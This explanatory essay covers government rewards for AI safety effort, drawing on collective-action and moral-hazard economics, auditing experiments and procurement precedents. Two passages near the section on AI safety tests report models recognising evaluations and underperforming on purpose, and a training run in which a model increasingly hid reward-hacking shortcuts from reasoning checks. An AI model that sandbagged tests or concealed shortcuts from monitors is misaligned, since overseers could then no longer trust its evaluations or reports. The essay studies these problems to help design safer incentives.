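# Government incentives for AI safety: rewards for firms and states that contribute, and their record in other industries

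## What a selective incentive is and when it makes safety work pay

Government incentives for AI safety are rewards that a state gives to companies, or to other states, for reducing the harm that artificial intelligence systems might cause. They include government contracts, tax credits, time on publicly funded computers, partial protection from lawsuits and official recognition. Economists call such rewards selective incentives, a term that covers private rewards given only to those who contribute to a shared good and penalties imposed only on those who don't. The term comes from Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), a book about why some unions, farm associations and lobbies keep their members while most groups with a common interest never organize. In AI, the most important actors are the frontier developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google)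 that train the most capable general-purpose models. They contribute through safety effort, which means using money, staff or computing power, or accepting delays, to reduce harm from their systems.

### Which benefits are private and which are shared

Some safety effort pays for itself. A travel agency whose chatbot gives customers wrong legal advice about cancellations loses reputation and money, so it will pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modeled a market in which one provider sells access to its model to several competing firms. Only the firms bear the cost of errors directly, but the provider can charge more for a safer model. Competition generally pushes the firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit, while the provider may spend too little because its customers keep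 part of the value of its safety work when they bargain over fees. These conditions favor safety investment because the firms harmed by the errors are also the ones paying for the model. Tsoy's analysis does not cover catastrophic risks.

Even paying customers do not always reward safety. In 1956 Ford offered seat belts for a $9 surcharge and gained no advantage over Chevrolet. Three years later Volvo fitted the three-point belt, let its rivals use the design, and built a brand on safety. Arbel (2026) describes both cases in *Catalytic Regulation* and wants AI companies to follow Volvo's example. Ford's experience seems at least as relevant, because its belts gave it no advantage even though they would have protected the buyers themselves.

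Many of the people AI puts at risk are not the developer's customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a system that produces intimate images of people without their consent, where the harm to the victims does not appear in the developer's accounts. Companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread across many people, arrive late or are hard to trace.

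A public good is a benefit that nobody can be shut out of and that one party's use does not reduce. A low risk of catastrophe is a public good because a developer that stops its model from helping someone build a biological weapon cannot limit the protection to its own subscribers. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, point out that safety methods come close to being public goods too. A company can keep a technique secret for a while, but once it publishes, a rival can use the technique without taking anything away from the inventor. The chips, money and researchers that produce the technique are private goods, since a chip that is running a safety test can't train the next product at the same time. A company therefore uses up its own resources on safety work even when others share the results.

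Public trust in the industry falls somewhere between. If one developer causes a serious accident, customers and legislators will probably trust the others less, including the careful ones. Trust is therefore a shared good among developers, and each can free ride on it by enjoying the benefit while leaving the others to maintain it.

The shared part may be very large. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) found that in most of the scenarios it modeled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk would be worthwhile, even with no value placed on future generations. For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion a year. The estimate depends heavily on how much risk each dollar removes, which nobody knows well.

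### Why a common interest is not enough

Developers will not necessarily make their industry safer, even if every one of them would be better off in a safer industry. Olson's book argues that a shared interest in a result does not ensure that members of a group will work for it. He starts with a competitive market. Every producer of a crop would like a higher price, and the price would rise if all of them produced less. But a single producer who cuts back sells less and gets the same price as before, so nobody cuts back. The same problem arises with paying for a lobby, joining a strike or attending a union meeting. Each contributor gives up money or time and receives only a small share of the resulting benefit, and would have received that share anyway if others had contributed.

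Goodwill alone rarely persuades people to contribute enough to a shared benefit. Olson's test case was the nation-state, which can appeal to patriotism, ideology and a common culture, and which provides things nearly everyone wants. Yet he observed that no major state in modern history has been able to fund itself through voluntary contributions.

The argument applies fully only to large groups. In a small group, one member may gain enough to provide the shared good alone, or the members may notice who is shirking and negotiate an agreement. Frontier developers are few, but they may still provide too little safety, for two reasons. Olson expected that small groups, in most cases, would voluntarily provide less of a shared good than would be best for their own members. And the amount that is best for the developers doesn't account for the benefit to everyone else. *The Role of Cooperation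 in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how both shortfalls could arise together if each company cuts back on safety to move faster, leaving the industry with less safety than society needs and less than the companies would have preferred.

Anthropic has explained its own conduct in much the same way. Its first safety policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It replaced that policy in February 2026, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, identifies a collective action problem as the company's main justification. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists measures that the whole industry should take, but the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." A company loosening a promise has an obvious interest in this explanation, but the pattern is what Olson's theory predicts.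 In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had introduced its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse on its own and at reasonable cost, but that the stronger measures in its earlier policy might be impossible without collective action.

### How a private benefit changes the choice

Olson's answer was that large groups act only when individuals face a private reward for contributing or a private punishment for staying out. The punishment can be a picket line or a rule that only union members may work in a plant. As a reward, the early American railroad unions sold accident insurance to members at a time when many insurers would not cover railroad workers. This drew in men who would have received any general wage increase without joining.

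The American Farm Bureau is the case closest to a government program. Under the Smith-Lever Act of 1914, the federal government shared with the states the cost of county agents, who taught farmers better methods. Many states would pay for an agent only where local farmers had formed an association, and these associations grew into the Farm Bureau. Members received technical publications and were served first by the agent, while nonmembers usually came last or got no help. By 1921 the national federation had 466,000 members. Critics then objected to public money supporting a lobby, and a new agreement limited what agents could do for the Bureau or for its members alone. Membership fell to 163,000 by 1933, although the Bureau was winning laws that farmers wanted in those years. Those laws helped all farmers, whereas the agents' help had gone mainly to members.

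Membership recovered, at first because county agents were handing out New Deal farm aid, and later because the Bureau offered other benefits only to members. Its affiliated companies sold some kinds of insurance only to members, and its cooperatives generally paid dividends only to them. From 1953 it had more than 1.5 million members. Olson inferred the cause mostly from the timing, but farm incomes collapsed in the early 1930s, so farmers may instead have left because they could not afford the dues. Comparing two neighboring states helps separate these explanations. The slump hit both Illinois and Iowa, but Illinois, which led in these member-only businesses, went from a tenth fewer members than Iowa in 1925 to twice as many in 1933.

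### The condition a reward has to meet

The logic fits in one line. Let *c* be what a safety measure costs the firm, *b* the private benefit it brings the firm, and *s* the selective incentive. A firm that cares only about profit contributes when

*b* + *s* ≥ *c*

The cost *c* includes direct spending, what the same engineers and chips would have earned on other work, and any sales lost to delay, so a company with plenty of cash can still skip a safety program. According to Arbel, OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date and later gave it 1% to 2%.

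Suppose a hypothetical safety program costs a developer $100 million and returns $30 million to it through fewer failures and more loyal customers. The program is worth $500 million to society, including the developer. The developer would lose $70 million by running the program, so it doesn't, and society forgoes a net gain of $400 million. The $70 million is the incentive gap, which is the cost of a safety measure minus its private benefit to the firm, and a reward must cover it. If a government pays exactly that amount, the developer breaks even and everyone else is $400 million better off ($470 million in benefits less the $70 million payment), before the costs of administration and of raising the tax. In practice the government would pay slightly more, since a firm that only breaks even has no reason to run the program.

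A $70 million fine for not running the program would have the same effect on the decision, but the developer's owners would bear the cost instead of taxpayers.

A reward works only if the government can withhold it. Olson's farmers would still benefit from a farm law if they left the Farm Bureau, and a careless AI developer cannot easily be excluded from the benefits of the industry's good reputation. But the government can give a contract or a tax credit to one firm and refuse it to another.

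The reward also has to depend on the contribution. Strictly, *s* is the difference between what the firm receives if it contributes and what it receives if it does not. Suppose the government gives $70 million to every developer, with no conditions. A developer that runs the program ends up with 30 + 70 − 100 = 0, and one that skips it keeps $70 million. The grant is as large as before, but *s* is zero and nothing changes. General support for the industry can even backfire. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), a theoretical paper, shows that making computing power cheaper can raise or lower safety, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with more computing. In the same model, a subsidy for a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals can often do harm, so choosing the firm with the better reputation is no substitute for tying the money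 to what the firm does. A proposed tax credit from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, tries to build in such a tie: a developer would have to spend more on qualifying research than it did the year before, and publish the findings. (A fast-growing developer might clear the first hurdle without any change of plan.)

Finally, the reward has to be large enough, which is hard to ensure because firms differ. For example, the same program might leave one developer $70 million worse off, a second $150 million worse off, and a third $10 million better off. A $70 million reward would persuade the first, be too small for the second, and pay the third for something it was going to do anyway. The government usually cannot see these gains and losses, and it sees firms' effort only through imperfect audits.

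### Who pays for the reward

Someone has to fund the $70 million, and the funding is itself a shared good. If developers tried to raise it through a voluntary association, each would prefer that the others pay. Olson recognized this second free-rider problem. Unorganized workers cannot force one another to join a large union, because they need an organization before they can enforce anything. In his account, a group can offer selective incentives only if it already has the power to compel or earns a surplus from some other business, as the Farm Bureau did from insurance.

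A government already has the power to compel, because it can tax. Spread over about 130 million American households, $70 million comes to roughly 54 cents each, against a benefit in the example of about $3.60 each. No household would organize a collection over such sums, and with taxation none has to. (No comparable authority can tax states, which makes rewards between countries a different problem.)

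Rewards funded by taxes are still open to lobbying. Olson also argued that small industries win tax breaks and favorable rulings because each of their few firms has a lot at stake. Frontier developers are in the same position, so they have good reason to lobby for generous rewards with loose checks, while a household that stands to lose 54 cents has little reason to watch them.

Proposals for AI already cover a wide range of rewards. Arbel's list includes tax credits for developers and for buyers of certified systems, preference in government purchasing, and prizes. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) also proposes taking tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spending the money on public safety projects. The table lists the main instruments for firms. Several of them cost the treasury little but still cost someone else money.

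| Instrument | What the firm receives | Who pays | What someone must verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | Contracts, or an advantage in bidding | Taxpayers, through any higher price | The product meets the safety terms |
| Tax credits and matched funding | A lower tax bill or a shared research cost | Taxpayers | The money went to safety work and is additional |
| Public computing power and sites | Chips, electricity or land | Taxpayers, and other users who wait | The firm keeps the safety conditions attached to access |
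| Legal protection | Less liability after an accident | Injured people, who recover less | The firm met the standard before the harm |
| Lighter penalties for reporting | A smaller fine | The public, through weaker deterrence | The report was prompt and complete |
| Insurance pricing | A lower premium | The insurer, unless claims fall too | The firm's actual level of risk |
| Faster approval or lighter regulation | Earlier sales, fewer inspections | The public, if a risk slips through | The safety record is real |
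| Public recognition | Reputation with customers and recruits | The agency, at small cost | The firm deserves the award |
| Membership benefits | Shared information and standing | Members, through dues | The member follows the body's rules |

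## Rewarding safety effort that regulators cannot see

A government can easily check that a developer has published a safety policy, but it is much harder to check whether the developer's engineers spent their time searching a new model for dangerous behavior or making it faster. Economists call this problem hidden action, because the party paying for the effort cannot observe it directly. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out the best contract for a payer who sees only a result that depends partly on effort and partly on luck. The payer should pay more when the result is stronger evidence of effort.

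Paying on such evidence is expensive. In one of Holmström's examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run before it breaks down. With Holmström's numbers, the best contract gets only half the effort that the owner would get by watching the repairman work. A stronger incentive would make the repairman's pay depend more on luck, and the owner would have to compensate him for that risk. The same paper proves that any further information about effort, however imperfect, can make both sides better off. A government can therefore reward safety work without a perfect measure of it, but it needs to know how much the imperfection will reduce effort or raise the payments.

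### The price of an imperfect test

Suppose the government pays the reward *s* to any developer that passes a test, which could be an inspection, a set of trial questions for the model or a review of documents. A developer that does the safety work passes with probability *p*. One that skips the work passes with probability *q*, through luck or because the test is easy. As before, the work costs the firm *c* and brings it a private benefit *b*. On average, doing the work leaves the developer with *b* + *ps* − *c*, and skipping it leaves *qs*. A developer that cares only about average profit does the work when

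*s*(*p* − *q*) ≥ *c* − *b*

The right side is the incentive gap, which was $70 million in the earlier example. With a perfect test (*p* = 1 and *q* = 0), a reward of $70 million is enough. With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.4, the reward must be $140 million. An honest developer passes 90% of the time, so the government pays $126 million on average, which is $56 million more than the gap. The developer could have expected to collect that extra $56 million for doing nothing (0.4 × 140).

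That is still worth paying for everyone else, who together receive $470 million in benefits. But the required reward rises quickly as the test gets easier to pass without effort. At *q* = 0.8 it must be $700 million, and the average payout of $630 million is more than everyone else gains. No reward works if *p* equals *q*.

Improving the test can be cheaper than raising the reward. With *p* at 0.95 and *q* at 0.1, the reward falls to about $82 million and the average payout to $78 million. The government would save money overall as long as the better inspection cost less than $48 million.

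These sums leave out gaming. Suppose a developer can spend $20 million preparing specially for the test and then pass 80% of the time without doing the real work. The reward would have to be $500 million to make honest work more profitable. If special preparation raised the pass rate above the honest developer's 90%, no reward would be large enough, because each extra dollar of reward would increase the return on gaming more than the return on honest work.

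### Effort moves toward whatever the payer measures

A test usually covers only part of the job. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled workers who have several duties, only some of which the employer can measure well. Their leading example was a proposal to tie teachers' pay to students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to drill the tested skills. In the model, the critics are right if the duties compete for the same time and attention, because a stronger reward for one duty then draws effort away from the others. In that case, the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonus, even if one duty can be measured well.

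Safety tasks probably compete in this way, because a developer has a limited number of experienced safety researchers and chips. If the government pays for high scores on a test of whether a model refuses to help with weapons, the developer has a reason to move researchers onto that test. Some of them will come from work that is harder to score, such as looking for failures that nobody has listed yet. The score could then improve while overall risk rises. The distortion is smaller if the developer can hire more safety researchers.

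Holmström (2016) describes several real cases in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. After a US law tied consequences for schools to test scores, investigators found cheating in 44 of the 56 Atlanta schools they examined, and found 178 teachers and principals guilty of correcting students' answers. He also thinks that pressure on BP's exploration arm to produce measurable results probably contributed to the company's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Finding oil is easy to measure, whereas a short delay in repairing a backup system seems to carry little risk at the time.

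In this model, the payer has two remedies besides better measurement. The first is to weaken the incentives for whatever competes with the neglected task. For example, a government that gives contracts to whichever company ships first could stop doing so. The second is to split the job, giving strong bonuses to people whose work is easy to measure and steady pay to everyone else. For AI, that might mean performance rewards for developers that fix known security flaws and ordinary grants for open-ended safety research.

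### Paying for inputs, processes or outcomes

The simplest rewards pay for inputs such as spending, staff or computing time. Accountants can verify these, and when a firm promises a specific amount, outsiders can at least notice a shortfall, as they did with OpenAI's pledge of computing power to its safety team. But a firm can relabel research it was already doing, or spend the money badly. Arbel accepts that safety research is hard to tell apart from general development, but he thinks elaborate schemes to exploit a modest subsidy would be "economically irrational", since developers already have every reason to invest in capability and would risk their reputations.

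That argument treats the company as a single decision maker, but managers can gain from actions that hurt the company. At Wells Fargo, an American bank, some managers opened accounts without their customers' knowledge because their bonuses depended on sales. According to figures in Holmström's lecture, the fake accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million and cost it $185 million in penalties. They also badly damaged its reputation. A research director with a tax-credit target to meet could face the same temptation.

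Rewards for processes go to firms that publish a safety framework or complete an audit. Officials can quickly confirm either one, but a framework can commit the firm to very little, and the firm can change it later, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Audits can also lack substance. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent inspection of the leading developers, that auditing could turn into "a checkbox exercise."

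The public cares about outcomes, and they can be a reasonable basis for a reward when harms are frequent, but they are close to useless for rare catastrophes. Suppose a careful developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a careless one has a 1 in 100 chance. The careful developer then earns a reward for a clean year with probability *p* = 0.999, and the careless one with probability *q* = 0.99. Because the difference is only 0.009, closing a $70 million gap takes a reward of about $7.8 billion, which the government would pay almost every year to careful and careless developers alike. Paying once a decade is cheaper, because one prize then motivates ten years of work. But closing the total gap of $700 million still takes a prize of about $8.2 billion, and the careless developer has a 90% chance of collecting it.

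A catastrophe, by contrast, is strong evidence of carelessness, because the careless developer in this example is ten times as likely to cause one. A $7.8 billion penalty would therefore have the same effect as the yearly reward, and a careful developer would pay it once in a thousand years on average. Holmström describes a similar theoretical result by the economist James Mirrlees, in which very harsh and very rare punishments come close to the ideal contract, but he calls the example extremely unrealistic. An AI developer that had just caused a catastrophe might not have $7.8 billion to pay.

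Near misses happen more often than catastrophes and so provide more information. But the developer is usually the first to know about them, so rewarding developers for having few near misses also rewards them for not reporting the ones they have.

### What AI safety tests measure

Tests of the model itself avoid some of these problems, because anyone with access can run them before harm occurs and repeat them cheaply. But a good score is hard to interpret. Studies have found that scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, rise strongly with a model's general capability, as Arbel acknowledges. A reward for high scores would then go mostly to the developer with the most capable model, for progress it was going to make anyway.

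A partial fix is to score each model against others of similar capability, so that progress common to all of them cancels out. Holmström recommends such comparisons when outside conditions affect everyone's results. But he warns that people who work together cooperate less when their pay depends on outdoing one another. Frontier developers rewarded this way would have a new reason to keep their safety techniques secret, which would work against the policy's aim of producing a public good.

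A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. This can make a dangerous model look safe, because it behaves unusually well or hides an ability that would have triggered restrictions. This raises *q* even if the developer has done nothing dishonest. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in a separate section of its chemical and biological risk assessment.

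Training can also make a measure unreliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before it answers. A shortcut is a way to get a high score without doing the task as intended. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any released product. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's longer report. During training, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the model's reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant.

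An inspector who counted admissions would have concluded that this model was getting more honest. Google cites this case as a reason it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. A government that tied money to clean-looking reasoning would give every developer a motive to deliberately make its models' reasoning look clean, as Google did by accident.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

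A test score reveals little on its own, so much depends on the people who run the tests and investigate beyond the scores. In most industries, the company under inspection chooses and pays them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with a different arrangement in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit with pollution readings from three visits. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their license for false reports. But each plant hired its own auditor and paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

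The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers chose half of them at random, assigned their auditors by lottery, and paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, so the more accurate half of auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

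At the plants that kept the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% were. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

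These figures give a rough estimate of *q*. About 44% of readings under the old system were actually over the limit, so auditors passed around two thirds of the violations, compared with about one in seven under the new system. If an honest firm always passed, that change would cut the reward needed to close a $70 million gap from about $200 million to $81 million.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, mainly from their wastewater, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Better auditing changed behavior where the result could bring a serious penalty, which fits how the regulator punished violations. It kept its harshest measures, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mostly for plants far over the limit, so a plant slightly over had little to fear from an honest report.

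The pollution estimate is less certain than the one for false reports, because it shrinks by a third to a half when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. They also changed several things at once and cannot say how much each one mattered. However, reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus itself had an effect. They tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers who repeated the measurements might have started to collude with the auditors.

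### Auditing frontier developers

AI evaluators have some of the same incentives that auditors in Gujarat had under the old system. Developers who let outsiders see non-public information usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. An evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Many of the Gujarat auditors falsified their findings despite formal safeguards, though this doesn't mean that AI evaluators do the same.

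If AI regulation copied the Gujarat reforms, a public body would assign the evaluators, pay them from a fund that all developers contributed to, and have a second team repeat a random share of the tests on the same version of the model. The repeat tests would be harder to interpret than pollution readings, for which everyone uses the same instruments. Two competent teams can get different results from one model, depending on how hard each pushes it. An evaluator also needs time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such settings. Developers would presumably resist handing their secrets to an auditor they had not chosen.

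*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for auditors to disclose their financial ties, for standard contract terms that keep companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and for waiting periods when people move between auditing and industry. It also recommends a body to supervise auditors, modeled on the board that oversees corporate auditors in the United States, and urgent work on other ways to pay them. It does not go as far as recommending that auditors be assigned at random. Some of its authors work at organizations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more demand for audits, though the proposed rules would bind them as well.

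The paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level 1 and recommend that level as a baseline for all frontier AI. Level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more access to internal information and an assessment of the whole company, including models used only internally. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so a government that starts paying for audited safety now will be relying partly on claims that auditors cannot verify.

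Even a good audit goes out of date within days or weeks if the developer changes the model or the software around it. The paper therefore proposes that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. A reward tied to the finding could lapse with it, so a developer could not pass the audit in January, remove a safeguard in February and keep the money for the rest of the year.

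## Government purchasing as a reward for safer suppliers

Governments already spend heavily on software, so they can reward audited safety without creating a new payment. They can steer contracts to suppliers that take more care. But the supplier's reward is only the profit on a contract, which is much smaller than the price.

The developer in the earlier example would lose $70 million by running its safety program. A $1 billion contract at a 20% margin would earn it $200 million, so the prospect of that contract offsets the loss only if the program raises the developer's chance of winning by at least 35 percentage points (0.35 × 200 = 70). That is a large effect for one criterion among many, and the calculation assumes that the buyer can tell which developers ran the program. If developers that ran it pass the buyer's safety test 90% of the time and the others pass 40% of the time, passing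 has to raise the chance of winning by at least 70 points (0.35 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7).

A developer can more easily justify the cost of the program when many agencies ask for the same thing, because it pays once and can cite the program in every bid. With a perfect test and five such contracts on offer, 7 points on each would be enough.

### Four ways to favor a safer supplier

The simplest tool is an eligibility condition, which excludes any supplier that does not meet it. Its value to a supplier depends on how many rivals also qualify. Suppose several identical developers are considering the $1 billion contract. If two qualify, each can expect $100 million in profit, which more than covers the gap. If a third qualifies, the expected profit falls to $67 million each, and none recovers the cost. On its own, this contract therefore pays for only two safety programs. The condition also leaves the buyer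 with only two bidders, who will probably charge more, and gives neither a reason to exceed the minimum.

A scoring preference can reward suppliers that go further. The buyer awards points for safety as well as for price and quality, so a supplier with a better audit scores higher. But those points change the winner only when the bids are close. If safety counts for 10 points out of 100 and the leading bids are usually 20 points apart on everything else, safety work will rarely decide a contract.

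With a price preference, the buyer treats the safer supplier's bid as if it were lower. A 7% preference on a $1 billion contract would let a supplier that was going to win anyway charge $70 million more, exactly enough to cover the gap. A supplier that wins only half the time would have to charge 14% more to cover the same gap on average. Taxpayers pay the extra amount, but they can see how much it is.

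A government can also promise, before a product exists, to buy one that meets a written specification. Only a developer that meets the specification gets the contract, so the work raises the chance of a sale from zero to 100 percent. In the example, a $350 million contract would then be enough.

The best-known purchase guarantees are for vaccines. In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine if regulators cleared it. An earlier scheme promised to help buy pneumococcal vaccine for poor countries. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that donors committed $1.5 billion, companies developed three vaccines, and more than 150 million children received them. Some of the vaccines were already in late development when the scheme began, so the guarantee probably did more for production and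 supply than for invention.

Arbel cites Operation Warp Speed, the program behind the American COVID-19 purchases, as a model for AI. His proposed "AI Safety Charter" would reward developers that lead on safety with priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data for safety research. But vaccine purchase guarantees relied on clinical trials and a regulator to decide whether the product worked, and AI safety has no comparable test. A purchase guarantee therefore seems better suited to a narrow product, such as software that detects one kind of attack, than to a "safe model" in general.

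### Cloud services: one security check for many agencies

The closest precedent in software is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the US government set up in 2011 to check the security of cloud services before agencies use them. A service must pass this check to be eligible for agency use. The provider adopts a standard set of security controls, which are stricter for services where a breach would do more damage, and hires an outside assessor to test them. An agency (or, until recently, a joint board) then decides whether to authorize the service. Other agencies can reuse the authorization instead of starting again.

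The program has grown quickly. GAO, the office that audits federal programs for Congress, found that the authorizations in use at 24 major agencies rose from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) reports that the figure had reached 1,478 by April 2023, when 300 services had an authorization. Reuse spreads the cost of a check over many sales. The U.S. Congress stated in legislative findings that 239 providers were authorized at the end of fiscal year 2021 and that authorizations had been reused more than 2,700 times, or about 11 times per provider. But GAO's David Hinchman told Federal News Network that agencies' trust in one another's authorizations was not working as well as people would like.

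Eight providers gave GAO estimates of what an authorization cost them, ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million. The estimates are hard to compare because they cover different expenses. One provider's $367,000 covered only the assessor, while a small business's $3 million also covered staff, contractors and new infrastructure. At a 20% margin, a provider would need $18.5 million in extra sales to recover the highest estimate, which would be easy for a large cloud company but a serious obstacle for a small one.

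Delay may be the bigger deterrent. Providers told GAO that they struggled to find an agency to sponsor them, waited too long for replies and got inconsistent treatment from assessors. Some providers were partway through the old process when the program changed its governing board, and the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability (2024) complained that the change left them with "indefinite uncertainty and monitoring costs."

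The program made some suppliers change their systems. Providers reported that they had to update their infrastructure to meet the federal requirements, and three of the eight included that work in their cost estimates. This is decent evidence that the program increased security effort, because the companies paid for upgrades they had not already made. But GAO examined usage, costs and obstacles, not breaches, so its review does not measure how much safer the services became. The assessors also have a conflict of interest, because the providers they assess hire them, as the polluting plants in Gujarat hired their auditors.

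Agencies weakened the reward by buying from suppliers that had not earned it. The White House budget office requires agencies to use FedRAMP, yet nine reported using unauthorized services in early fiscal year 2023. The earlier GAO review found 15 such agencies, one of which used 90 unauthorized services. A provider that can sell to the government without authorization has much less reason to pay for it. GAO partly blamed the budget office for not adequately monitoring compliance.

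### Defense suppliers: from self-attestation to outside checks

The US Department of Defense first tried a cheaper method, letting suppliers judge their own compliance with its security rules. It gave contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information until the end of 2017 to adopt NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2019 the department's inspector general audited a small group of these contractors and found that they did not consistently apply the required protections, including basic ones such as strong passwords.

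From late 2020, contractors also had to report a score on a scale from −203 to 110. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, reported 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its true score was −142. According to the Justice Department, the company corrected its report only in June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena, and it agreed in 2025 to pay $4.6 million to settle the case. One case is little evidence of how common false scores are, but it shows how much a self-assessment can differ from an outside one. When suppliers grade themselves, a careless firm can pass nearly as often as a careful one, and only the risk of prosecution deters it from inflating its score.

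The department responded in 2019 by announcing the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC. Suppliers with the least sensitive information still assess themselves every year. Most that handle more sensitive information need a three-year certificate from an accredited outside assessor, and government staff assess suppliers on the most sensitive programs. Industry complained about the cost, the department redesigned the program in 2021, and the rule that puts CMMC into contracts took effect on November 10, 2025. The first year relied mostly on self-assessment. Under the published schedule, outside certification would start to become a routine condition of new contracts on November 10, 2026, with full coverage two years later.

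It is too early to know whether certification has improved security, but the timetable is discouraging for AI. Almost nine years separate the deadline for the original security requirements from the start of routine outside checks, while a frontier developer replaces its best model several times a year.

### When a requirement reaches a supplier's other customers

Government contracts would improve safety more if suppliers also took more care with the products they sell to other customers. The best evidence that this can happen comes from buildings. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) compared California cities that required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a private standard for environmentally friendly construction, with similar cities that had no such rule, and followed both groups over time. The rules did not bind private developers, but those in cities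 with a rule adopted LEED more often. More local suppliers in these cities, such as architects and contractors, also invested in LEED expertise.

Greener cities may be more likely both to pass such rules and to attract green private buildings. Matching cities on measured characteristics cannot fully remove such a selection effect, but the study also used other statistical methods to address it and still found that the rules had an effect. The study measured adoption of the standard rather than energy saved.

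The paper suggests that the rules broke a deadlock. Private developers did not ask for LEED buildings because few architects knew how to design them, and architects did not train because few clients asked. City contracts gave the first architects a reason to train, and they could then offer the same skill to private clients at little extra cost.

The results were much less hopeful in *Using Public Procurement to Implement Environmental Policy* (Lundberg, Marklund and colleagues, 2015), which examined Swedish public contracts for cleaning services and found that environmental requirements had, at most, a weak effect on suppliers' decisions to bid. The requirements may have been too lax to change anything. Cleaning also differs from architecture in that a cleaning company can use a greener product in a town hall and its usual one everywhere else.

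A government requirement is more likely to spread to a supplier's other customers when most of the cost is fixed, as with training or redesign, and when keeping two versions of the product would be expensive. It is also more likely to spread when the government is a large share of the supplier's market, since a supplier will not rebuild its whole product for a minor customer. A common standard lets other buyers ask for the same thing, and reliable verification gives them a reason to trust that a product meets it. FedRAMP provides both, because it uses standard controls and lists authorized services on a public website. But several large cloud companies run separate versions of their services for government, so the federal upgrades may not reach private customers.

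AI developers can also make separate versions of a model for government customers. Anthropic offers national security agencies Claude Gov, a model with different safeguards and looser terms of use than its commercial product. If a contract required an extra filter on a government model, the developer could leave the filter off for everyone else. Requirements for protecting model files from theft, or for testing a model before making specialized versions, would be much harder to confine to one customer. Governments that want their contracts to improve safety more widely should therefore write requirements for the company and its core model, not only for the product they receive.

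### What governments ask of AI suppliers

US federal rules for buying AI mostly set minimum conditions. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the White House budget office told agencies to protect government data, avoid dependence on a single vendor and buy American AI where they can. A second memo that year, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, required contracts for language models to demand truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and asked suppliers for basic documents such as an acceptable use policy. These memos show that the government is willing to use AI purchases for goals other than price and quality, but neither gives developers a bidding advantage for doing more than their rivals to prevent catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

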